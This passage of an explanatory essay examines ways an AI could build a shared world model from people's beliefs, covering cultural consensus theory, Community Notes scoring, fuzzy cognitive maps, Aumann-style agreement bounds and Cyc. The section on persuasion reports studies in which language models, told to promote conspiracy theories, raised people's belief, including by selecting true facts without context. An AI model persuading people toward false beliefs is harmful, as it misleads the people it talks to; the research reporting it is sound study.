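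*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies the theory to compare ten language models with respondents to the World Values Survey in ten countries. The researchers used six different prompts to ask each model to answer as someone from a given country would, and estimated separate answer keys for the people and the models on 12 topics. Some models had higher competence than people on some topics, but the researchers warn that this shows only closer agreement with the majority's answers.

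On corruption, the models' answer key matched the human one on 88% of questions in the five more ethnically uniform countries and 80% in the five more diverse ones. On science and technology, the keys matched on only 48% and 36% of questions. The models agreed with each other more than people did on both topics, even though they were mostly wrong about what people in these countries think about science and technology.

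An AI that used language models in place of people it couldn't interview would therefore risk finding a consensus that doesn't exist. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may match people better. But newer models would probably still violate the assumption of independence, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

The competence scores could also be misleading because Pothugunta and Lalor drop the minus sign from any negative score, so a respondent who consistently opposed the majority could count as highly competent. In the original theory, a negative score suggests that the group may not share an answer key.

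### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, treats agreement in almost the opposite way from consensus theory. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful, so forty like-minded anglers would count for much less than under consensus theory.

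Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the equation at the centre of the system. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n, where "helpful" is 1, "somewhat helpful" is 0.5 and "not helpful" is 0:

r(u,n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate. The user and the note each have a position on a line of disagreement, fᵤ and fₙ, and the predicted rating is higher if both are on the same side of zero. The remaining term, iₙ, is how helpful the note is to people regardless of their position. A computer finds the values of all these numbers that best predict the ratings, without any data on the users' politics.

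According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40. Suppose the people on the river rate two notes. The baseline is 0.2, nobody is unusually generous, the anglers are at +1 on the line and the other ten people are at −1. All forty anglers rate note A helpful, and the other ten all rate it unhelpful. The equation then has to predict 1 for the anglers and 0 for the others:

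0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

The solution is iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5. Twenty-eight of the anglers and seven of the others rate note B "helpful", which is 70% of each group, so iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. Note A has more support (80% against 70%), but only note B passes the threshold.

The real system is stricter than this. It penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large values of fₙ, so it attributes ratings to people's positions where possible. It also applies several other checks before X displays a note.

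### Are the displayed notes accurate?

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't the same as whether it is true. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, cite earlier research that found high agreement between Community Notes and expert fact-checkers. But *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used an AI system to check health notes that people had rated helpful, and 11.7% failed on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Two human experts then examined 89 of the relevant but incorrect notes and found claims that the cited sources didn't support, sources the writer had misread, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

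*Fact-check?* (2026) compares users' notes on 19,042 X posts with the verdicts of Grok, X's own chatbot, which users had asked about the same posts. Users had written critical notes on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false, and X displayed one on 27.5% of those. Of the posts that Grok judged true, 10.0% had critical notes, and X displayed one on 15.5% of those. So X displayed a correction on about 7% of the posts judged false and 1.6% of those judged true. Grok makes mistakes, and more than a third of the displayed notes on posts it judged true dealt with framing, context or details without disputing the main claim. The comparison still suggests that the ratings favour accurate corrections.

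The more serious weakness is that the system seldom reaches a decision. Of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined, X displayed about 12%, rejected about 3% and left the rest undecided. In the United States, X displayed 39.0% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.0% of those about presidential candidates and political parties.

Some of the undecided notes concern plain facts. In June 2026 a rumour spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. People wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared, according to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. In October the watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts with false claims about the US midterm elections, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that only 13 carried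 a note.

A consensus model built this way would leave out the cause of the decline, as would a model that contains only what everyone already accepts. A social network can display nothing, but the AI still has to decide whether to cut irrigation.

### Which disagreements count?

The result also depends on how many kinds of disagreement the equation allows for. X uses one line, which in the United States closely follows the political divide between left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and tried adding a second line. They tested each version on held-back ratings from a smaller, recent dataset. The typical error was 0.377 with no line, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third line made almost no difference.

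They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. To check that it didn't just reflect which topics are controversial, they estimated people's positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both subjects.

The second line matters for what X displays. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the notes X didn't display may simply be less helpful. Adding the second line wouldn't by itself lead X to display them, because their helpfulness scores are low with either one line or two. But it would let the designer choose whether a note must win support across both divides or only one, a choice that designers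 who use a single line make without realizing it.

In the river example, the designer might treat anglers and farmers as the two sides. If the more important divide is between people who trust the official water readings and people who don't, a statement could have support among both anglers and farmers even though everyone on one side of that divide rejects it.

### Rewarding people for agreeing

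Consensus theory measures agreement after people have answered. X also rewards agreement, which can change people's answers. Since September 2022, contributors have gained standing when their ratings match a note's final status and lost it when they don't. They need enough standing to write notes.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their closeness to a note's position fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The paper concludes that people in the minority began to rate strategically.

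Elon Musk also bought the company that autumn, and Community Notes expanded worldwide in December, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of everything else that changed. Newcomers probably don't explain the whole effect, though, because people who were already rating before the rule shifted differently from those who joined afterwards.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable after accounting for their generosity and position. Someone who always disagrees with the majority can then keep their influence, as long as their ratings are consistent. In their tests, this method predicted new ratings better than X's own. It would preserve the influence of the biologist, whose answers are consistent but unpopular, but it would do the same for a farmer who is consistently wrong.

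### Community Notes in 2026

People who rate notes on X now spend much of their time judging notes written by AI. X opened the system to automated writers in July 2025. Indicator, a news outlet, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Since February, X has also tested a feature in which AI drafts a note and people refine it.

However, adding more writers doesn't produce more agreement. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that the bot's notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, often reached the threshold, while notes saying that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer met a very hostile reception. Writers must get a certain share of their notes accepted to keep their full allowance, so the bot's developer had it write more about health in general to keep its acceptance rate up. This requirement gives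 writers a reason to avoid the subjects on which people most need correcting.

Other companies are copying the approach anyway. Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version in 2025, and The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, warned in March that the system is slow and open to manipulation. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, research on X's version suggests that 5–20% of raters acting in bad faith could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

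### Pooling diagrams of causes

Consensus theory and Community Notes both produce a list of accepted statements. A diagram of causes would be more useful to an AI choosing between irrigation and stocking, which has to predict the effects of each. The maps researchers collected from people in the Baltic cod fishery are diagrams of this kind, called fuzzy cognitive maps. They are "fuzzy" because each arrow has a strength, instead of just being there or not.

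Such a map can run as a simple simulation. Each thing on it has a level, and at every step the computer updates the levels with a rule such as

xᵢ(next) = f(xᵢ + Σ wⱼᵢxⱼ)

where xᵢ is the current level of thing i, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the arrow from thing j to thing i, and f keeps the result within a fixed range. The computer repeats this until the levels settle. It then makes a change, such as holding irrigation at a lower level, and runs the map again to see which levels end up higher or lower. The result is a direction and a rough relative size. It doesn't say how many fish there will be or when.

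The usual way to pool maps is to average the strength of each arrow. This can combine knowledge that no single person has. Suppose a farmer knows that pumping lowers the river (an arrow of strength −0.8) but has never thought about how that affects fish. An angler has noticed that more young trout survive when the water is high (+0.6) but knows nothing about the pumps. The pooled map contains both arrows, so it shows that pumping harms young trout, which neither had worked out.

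The size of that harm depends on what the missing arrows mean. If the AI counts each one as a zero, the averages are −0.4 and +0.3, and multiplying along the chain gives an effect of −0.12. If it averages only over the people who drew each arrow, the effect is −0.48, four times as strong. Counting a missing arrow as zero makes sense only for people who considered the connection and rejected it, so the AI would have to ask people whether they had.

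It could also treat each possible arrow as a yes-or-no question and use consensus theory to decide which ones belong on the map. The shared-error problem would remain, because if most people wrongly left out an arrow, the connection would appear not to exist.

The fishery studies are the best evidence on whether pooled maps are any good. Their most awkward finding is that a simple average of people's maps can get worse as more people are included.

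This can happen in the river example. Suppose the true strength of the arrow from warm water to the survival of young trout is −0.6. The anglers put it at −0.1, the farmers at −0.2 and the biologist at −0.9. The plain average over all fifty people is about −0.13. If forty more anglers take part, it moves to about −0.12, slightly further from the truth. Averaging within each group first, then across the three groups, gives −0.4 however many anglers join. Extra anglers no longer outvote everyone else, so they can only help, by cancelling out one another's individual errors.

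Averaging by group works here because the groups make different mistakes. If the true strength were −0.1, the anglers would be right and the plain average would be much more accurate than the group average. The designer also has to decide what counts as a group, and that choice could move the map towards or away from the biologist's answer. The Baltic study examined whether differences between people's maps are related to their social identity. This is relevant to whether groups should be defined by occupation, but it doesn't show whether a pooled map would be right about the cod.

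Even the test on the pike fishery measures accuracy only indirectly, because it compares the anglers' average map with scientists' understanding and not with what happened to the pike. Agreement between two groups with such different experience is better evidence than agreement among anglers alone. But some anglers read fishing magazines that report what scientists think, and scientists learn some of what they know from anglers, so both groups can make the same mistake. A more direct test would be to use the pooled map and the scientists' map to forecast how fish numbers will change when someone cuts irrigation on a real river, then compare both forecasts with a count of the fish.

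## Would people's models converge if they exchanged enough information?

Averages, votes and answer keys all use the beliefs people already have. If the people on the river could talk until they agreed, the AI could act on the result, and nobody would have to choose an aggregation rule. A famous theorem suggests that ideally rational people would always reach agreement, but only if they already have more in common than real people do.

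### Agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other make their probabilities common knowledge by telling each other what they are.

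Suppose Alice and Bob have a coin that may be lopsided, and both think every bias is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Alice gets heads, so she gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. Bob gets tails, so he gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Alice and Bob can't stop at 2/3 and 1/3, because their probabilities can't both be common knowledge while they differ. Suppose a bystander has the same prior and knows only what is common knowledge between them. The bystander doesn't know what Alice saw, but knows that it led her to 2/3. Since everything she could have seen, given the common knowledge, would lead her to 2/3, the bystander must also say 2/3. By the same reasoning about Bob, the bystander must say 1/3, but nobody can hold both probabilities at once.

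Knowing each other's probability estimates isn't enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives an abstract example, which can be adapted to the river. A tagged trout is in one of four pools, all equally likely, and pools 1 and 4 are shaded. The angler knows whether the trout is in the upper pair (1 and 2) or the lower pair (3 and 4). The biologist has a sensor in pool 4, so she knows only whether the trout is there. Each knows which pools the other can tell apart.

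The trout is in pool 1. The angler gives a 1/2 chance that it is in the shade, and the biologist, who has ruled out only pool 4, gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, yet they disagree. This is possible because the biologist can't be sure the angler knows the biologist's number. For all the biologist knows, the trout is in pool 3, and then the angler wouldn't know whether the sensor had gone off.

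The biologist says "one third" aloud, so everyone learns that the trout isn't in pool 4. The angler still says "one half". If the trout were in the lower pair, the angler would now know it was in pool 3, out of the shade, and would have said "zero". So the biologist concludes that the trout is in the upper pair and changes the estimate to one half. They now agree, although neither has described any evidence.

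### How long would the conversation take?

Two people who know a great deal might have to talk for years before they agreed. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected this to explain why honest people disagree, but found that it doesn't. If two people with the same prior take turns to state their current estimates, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

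1/(δε²)

messages. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

| Largest gap that counts as agreement (ε) | Chance of agreeing (1 − δ) | Most messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1,000,000 |

The proof tracks the average of their squared estimates. As people learn, their estimates tend to move away from the middle and towards 0 or 1, which raises this average. As long as the probability that the two disagree by more than ε is above δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. People don't need to give exact numbers. If they say only "high", "medium" or "low", the process takes longer by at most a constant factor.

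Such conversations would be very unlike real ones. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice replies that she would say 90%. Aaronson shows that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a small increase to 15%. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

People can agree on a probability without pooling what they know. Suppose trout die if exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is independently equally likely to be open or shut. The farmer can see one valve and the angler can see the other. Both give the trout a 1/2 chance of dying, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. If they told each other whether their valves were open, they would know whether the trout will die. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions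 the estimate people agree on is also approximately correct.

Since the length of conversations isn't the obstacle to agreement, Aaronson blames the assumption that people have a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi defended this assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Other defenders ask how much you should trust an opinion if you know that with different genes you would hold the opposite one. Aaronson replies that children at Sunday school are to some extent acquiring a prior, rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions. And a person can calculate what they would believe if they had someone else's prior without having any reason to adopt it.

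This seems to describe people accurately. An AI could still ask fifty people to reason from a common prior as an exercise, but someone would have to choose the prior, and that choice would settle many of their disagreements in advance.

### Many people and many questions

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this work to groups of people and AI systems that start with different priors. The framework has four main quantities:

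| Symbol | Meaning | On the river |
|---|---|---|
| M | The number of questions to agree on | 2 (would cutting irrigation work, and would stocking?) |
| N | The number of people and AI systems | 51 |
| ε | The largest gap that counts as agreement | 0.05 |
| δ | The acceptable chance of a larger gap | 0.05 |

Nayebi intends the questions to be about values, such as helpfulness and privacy, but they could also be about facts, because formally a question only has to assign a number from 0 to 1 to every possible state of the world. Aumann's theorem covers exact agreement between two perfect reasoners on one question. Nayebi also covers approximate agreement, any number of people and questions, limited reasoning, garbled messages, and people who take longer to consult than machines.

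The first result is a lower bound. In some cases, no way of communicating can bring the group to agreement with fewer bits than some constant multiple of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The constant isn't specified, so the formula shows how the amount of communication grows but not how much is needed in total. Communication grows a hundredfold with ten times as many people and tenfold with ten times as many questions. Narrowing the acceptable gap twentyfold, from 0.05 to 0.0025, only doubles the communication needed.

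A second bound shows what different priors add. It applies when no single bit of a message can change the odds by more than a fixed factor, and when the group uses a particular method to construct a common prior before going on to agree. The cost is then at least of the order

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

where ν measures how far apart the priors are and D is the number of possible states of the world. D can be enormous. A model of the river with 10 yes-or-no details has 1,024 possible states, and one with 30 has more than a billion. If everyone starts with the same prior, ν is zero and D drops out of the formula.

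These bounds describe the hardest cases, and real rivers have structure that makes agreement easier. Rain affects the water level and the water level affects the trout, so people can discuss one link at a time. But the bounds suggest that a group with different priors shouldn't try to agree on a complete model. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives and focusing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), points out that preparing a sandwich requires less agreement than running a nuclear power plant. On the river, the group could start with the two probabilities it needs to choose between irrigation and stocking.

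Nayebi also gives a procedure by which perfect reasoners with different priors eventually agree. They exchange estimates and rule out states of the world until their remaining beliefs could all have come from one prior, then continue from that prior. This relies on somebody learning something new whenever the group still disagrees. Suppose two people have seen the same evidence, and one says 0.8 and the other 0.2 only because their priors differ. Neither learns anything from the other's number, so they could repeat their estimates forever without agreeing. Aumann similarly argued in 1976 that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way to exchange information, but not if the differences between priors are innate.

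The framework also requires everyone to share one list of possible states and to know what kinds of information the others have, so it doesn't cover people who describe the river using different sets of possible states.

For reasoners with limited computing power, the number of steps needed to agree becomes impractically large. Nayebi considers two who already share a prior, have only one question, and count any gap up to 0.5 as agreement. The procedure would still take a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long. This figure is for one procedure, which makes the pair's conversation hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners, and people may manage with a much cruder one.

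In practice, limited reasoners who compare beliefs by sampling possible situations may miss disagreements about rare events. If two people's priors differ by only one part in a million, perhaps about the chance of a catastrophic flood, they may need around a million samples to notice.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

Evidence can make people's beliefs converge when conversation can't, if they agree about what the evidence means. The two people who started with 80% and 10% probabilities that low water was killing the fish were still far apart after one survey. After five independent surveys with the same result, they would be at 99.9% and 96%, so their different starting points would hardly matter.

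It is much harder if they disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose the biologist and a farmer both give a 0.5 chance that low water is killing the fish, and the water agency then reports that it is. The biologist thinks the agency would say so with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The farmer thinks the reverse, perhaps because the agency has a record of blaming irrigation for problems with other causes. By the rules of probability, the biologist's new belief is

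(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the farmer's is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

They agreed before the report and now disagree, though neither has made a mistake. If the agency independently makes the same finding two more times, their probabilities will be about 0.98 and 0.02.

This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the two people don't share a prior in Aumann's sense. Both start at 0.5, but their priors also cover what the agency would report in each situation, and they disagree about that. Telling each other their conclusions wouldn't help, since each already knows how the other interprets the report.

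The farmer's view of the agency is extreme, because the farmer treats its word as good evidence for the opposite. Someone who thinks the agency would blame low water whatever the truth would stay at 0.5. This milder distrust is probably more common, and it is enough to stop the two from converging.

A record of reports that both can check could bring them together. Suppose the farmer is only 90% sure that the agency gets things backwards, and allows a 10% chance that the biologist is right about the agency. The agency then correctly forecasts the water level at the bridge three times. If it is equally reliable on water levels and fish, the farmer should now be about 88% sure that the biologist is right about the agency. The report on the fish would then raise the farmer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.73, instead of lowering it to 0.26. So an AI meant to help people agree about fish might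 do well to start with something they can see for themselves. It would have to earn trust in its own reports in the same way.

### Do people change their minds?

People aren't ideal reasoners, and psychologists have often treated conspiracy theories as a prime example of beliefs that resist evidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence could change the minds of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of the belief by answering the evidence they had given. Others talked to it about an unrelated topic.

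In the first of two experiments, the conversations about conspiracies reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated ones did, and in the second by 12.3 points. The effect in the first experiment hadn't faded when the researchers checked after ten days and again after two months. These are large effects for conversations that lasted about eight minutes. But only 27% of the first experiment's treatment group ended up below 50, so most still thought their theory was at least as likely as not.

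Costello, Pennycook and Rand later ran two more experiments with 2,193 people to try to find out what caused the effect, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (*Just the Facts*, 2026). The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points in one experiment. In the other, it reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for an unrelated conversation.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
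|---|---|
| The researchers tell people in advance that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The AI informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI sends one tailored message, with no dialogue | 11.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference, although the experiments could have missed smaller differences. In a separate experiment with 955 people, described in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the effect persisted even when people thought they were talking to a human.

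In the 2024 experiments, the statement people rated often included their own evidence for the conspiracy, so someone could have lowered their rating because the AI had refuted a detail, while still believing in the conspiracy. *Just the Facts* tested this by leaving the details out of the statement, and belief still fell by 13.3 points.

The method also seems to work on theories that are still forming. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, in experiments run soon after each event.

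So people respond to evidence, even on subjects they care about. Trust matters, but less than the example of the farmer and the agency might suggest. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with fairly low trust still moved by about 11 points. These are averages, so some people could have moved the other way. The participants were paid survey-takers who had agreed to talk to an AI, and the most committed believers might not agree to that.

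The changes fall well short of convergence. In the stronger of the two 2026 experiments, the standard conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9. That would close only about a fifth of the gap between the believers and someone who gave these theories a 10% chance, from about 70 points to about 56.

### Persuasion in either direction

Talking with an AI can move people toward false beliefs or away from them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. People thought the AI gave stronger arguments and more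 new information when it argued for the theory.

Instructing the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from promoting a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0. The rise shrank partly because the AI sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Of four newer models, three raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a conspiracy. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

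After the first experiment, another AI conversation corrected the false claims, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Correcting claims this way requires knowing which ones are false, and in the river case nobody yet knows why the fish are dying.

In Aumann's exchange, Alice and Bob learn from each other, but in these experiments the researchers fixed the AI's position in advance, so only the person could change their mind. If an AI talked to each of the fifty people until they all gave similar answers, their consensus might reflect their pooled knowledge or only the AI's opinion. To help tell which had happened, researchers could record whether the AI's estimates also changed, for instance when a farmer described where the cormorants feed.

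People can also learn from one another through group discussion. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes using AI to make large-scale deliberation more effective, and using the results to guide institutions and AI systems. But the goal is to find people's considered preferences about the future, and a group can agree on those without anyone changing their mind about the facts.

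A group can also settle on wording that hides a disagreement. Everyone on the river could endorse "Something has to change before the trout can recover" while the anglers are thinking of more breeding adults, the farmers of fewer cormorants and the biologist of cooler water. To find out whether a discussion had changed anyone's model, the AI would have to ask each person privately, before and after, how likely each plan was to work.

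## Has a common model of the world already been written down?

Building a consensus model from interviews or discussions is slow, even for fifty people on one river. It would be much quicker if someone had already written down what people in general take to be true. The staff of Cyc tried to do this by writing a database of common sense by hand. Some researchers think language models, which learn from text people wrote for other reasons, have done it by accident.

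### Writing down the obvious

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. He thought programs made silly mistakes because they lacked knowledge too basic for anyone to mention. To make them less brittle, he told Stanford Magazine, "you need to prime the pump with vast quantities of consensus reality". *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat; they can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

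The software of the time couldn't extract such facts from text, because it needed the facts to understand the text. If police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are.

Cyc's staff used sentences like these to find out what readers already know. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". The head must be the horse's, but if the sentence mentions a wet roof instead, the roof must be the barn's. So horses have heads, and barns have roofs but no heads. The staff would generalise each fact as far as they could ("animals have heads") and translate it into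 formal logic. The statement that people love their children becomes

For all x and y: (Person(x) and Parent(x, y)) ⇒ Loves(x, y)

A program can then combine such statements. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step. Daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. The program concludes that the parent is probably smiling, and it can list every inference it made. Cyc's conclusions are therefore easy to audit, which is one of the requirements that Klingefjord and colleagues set for an alignment target.

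Nearly all of these rules have exceptions, so Cyc treats them as true by default. Lenat's team originally gave each rule a numerical certainty, but dropped the numbers because nobody knew whether the right figure was 0.99982 or something slightly different. Instead, Cyc compares arguments for and against a conclusion, and usually prefers the more specific one. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc concludes that a Spaniard from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. This works for many everyday questions, but the river AI needs to know whether cutting irrigation has a 0.4 or a 0.9 chance of working, and it can't get that from a rule that cutting irrigation "usually helps".

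Lenat was trying to record shared beliefs more than true ones. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), he writes that many common-sense beliefs are simplifications or misconceptions, but "what matters is the universality of the agreement". In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, the philosopher Jack Copeland describes Cyc's intended content more narrowly, as the consensus reality of a 20th-century Westerner.

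The method relied on the staff's own sense of what everybody knows. That sense is probably reliable for facts about peanut butter, but less so for whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale. Marti and colleagues found that people usually think they are in the majority even when hardly anyone agrees with them.

### From one world to thousands of contexts

At first, the team put all the statements into a single pool. By 1989 it held more than 100,000 rules, and keeping them consistent was increasingly difficult because a rule could be true in one context and false in another. People can see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. Vampires don't exist, except in *Dracula*. The advice to carry an umbrella when it rains applies only if you are going outside, have a free hand, live after the invention of the umbrella and aren't in a hurricane, and nobody could write all such conditions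 into every rule.

So the team divided Cyc into contexts, also called microtheories. *Microtheory*, a glossary entry from Cyc's developer, Cycorp, defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. Statements in different microtheories can contradict each other. In a 1991 passage that Copeland quotes, Lenat and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum wrote that a very large knowledge base didn't need to be consistent as a whole and probably couldn't be.

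Cyc can still move a statement from one context to another. If statement P depends on an assumption A that the new context doesn't share, the assumption becomes a condition:

P in the old context becomes A ⇒ P in the new one

Lenat's example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members believed a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In the context of a newspaper editorial, their claim becomes "If the cult's beliefs are right, a UFO is hiding behind the comet."

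In the river example, one microtheory could contain the farmers' belief that cormorants are killing the fish, and another the biologist's belief that warm water is. Cyc would keep both views and could work out what follows from each. But in a neutral context, the AI would have only "If the farmers are right, cormorants are killing the fish" and a similar statement about the biologist. Cyc avoids the contradictions that majority voting can produce, but does so by leaving the disputed question open.

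Contexts also made Cyc harder to build. Staff had to choose the right one for every new statement, and Cyc gave wrong answers when they chose badly. They seldom wrote down a context's assumptions, because doing so brought little immediate benefit. By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed locating each statement along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and level of detail.

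Copeland doubted that contexts would stop the contradictions from spreading. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose Cyc contains both "The river is low" and "The river isn't low". From the first statement, it follows that either the river is low or the world ended ten minutes ago. The second statement rules out a low river, so the world ended ten minutes ago. Because contexts can draw on each other's results, Copeland feared that one contradiction could spoil the whole database. Comparing arguments gives Cyc some protection, but Copeland thought its criteria for choosing between them were weak.

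A more serious problem for a planning AI is how Cyc represented causes around 1990. It recorded "X causes Y" as "if X, then Y" with the label "causal". In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever Y is true, whether or not X is true. If the trout recover because of a rainy summer, "if someone stocks the river, the trout recover" is also true, and the notation allows someone to label it causal. An AI that used this label to choose between stocking and irrigation could credit stocking with the effects of the rain.

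### How well did Cyc work?

Cyc became very large, although an early progress report, *Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense*, had aimed for around 100 million statements.

| Year | Hand-written statements | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | More than 100,000 | Hundreds |
| 1995 | About 1 million | Hundreds |
| 2023 | Tens of millions | About 10,000 |

By 2023, Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years of work. In 1995 Lenat had expected that the first million statements would soon allow Cyc to learn much of the rest by reading. But in 2023 Lenat and Marcus were still describing a database written by hand, so Cyc fell well short of its founder's prediction. Lenat had been more positive in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), which reports that a company called Lucid was bringing Cyc to market. He attributed this partly to the system's "doneness".

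Cyc's defenders can point to some practical uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many unreliable correlations between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one, such as a mutation affecting a protein, which eventually interferes with bone. Some chains also predicted other symptoms, which the researchers could check in the patients' records. This is close to what the river AI needs, because it separates correlations with a plausible mechanism from those without one.

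Outsiders have had trouble judging Cyc as a whole. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus's complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents or abilities. Marcus later wrote the sympathetic 2023 paper with Lenat. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Wolfram calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admits he never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

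The goal still has supporters. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru et al., 2025) reports on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed a successor to Cyc. They want an open resource that many people contribute to and that records the source and context of each piece of knowledge. This would help with a consensus model, because people could see who supplied a statement and dispute it. With Cyc, people outside the company can't easily find out which of its tens of millions of "obvious" statements they would reject.

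### Language as a collective world model

Unlike with Cyc, nobody chose a language model's contents statement by statement, and nobody can read them directly. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *Generative Emergent Communication* that such a model contains an approximation of a world model that people built together.

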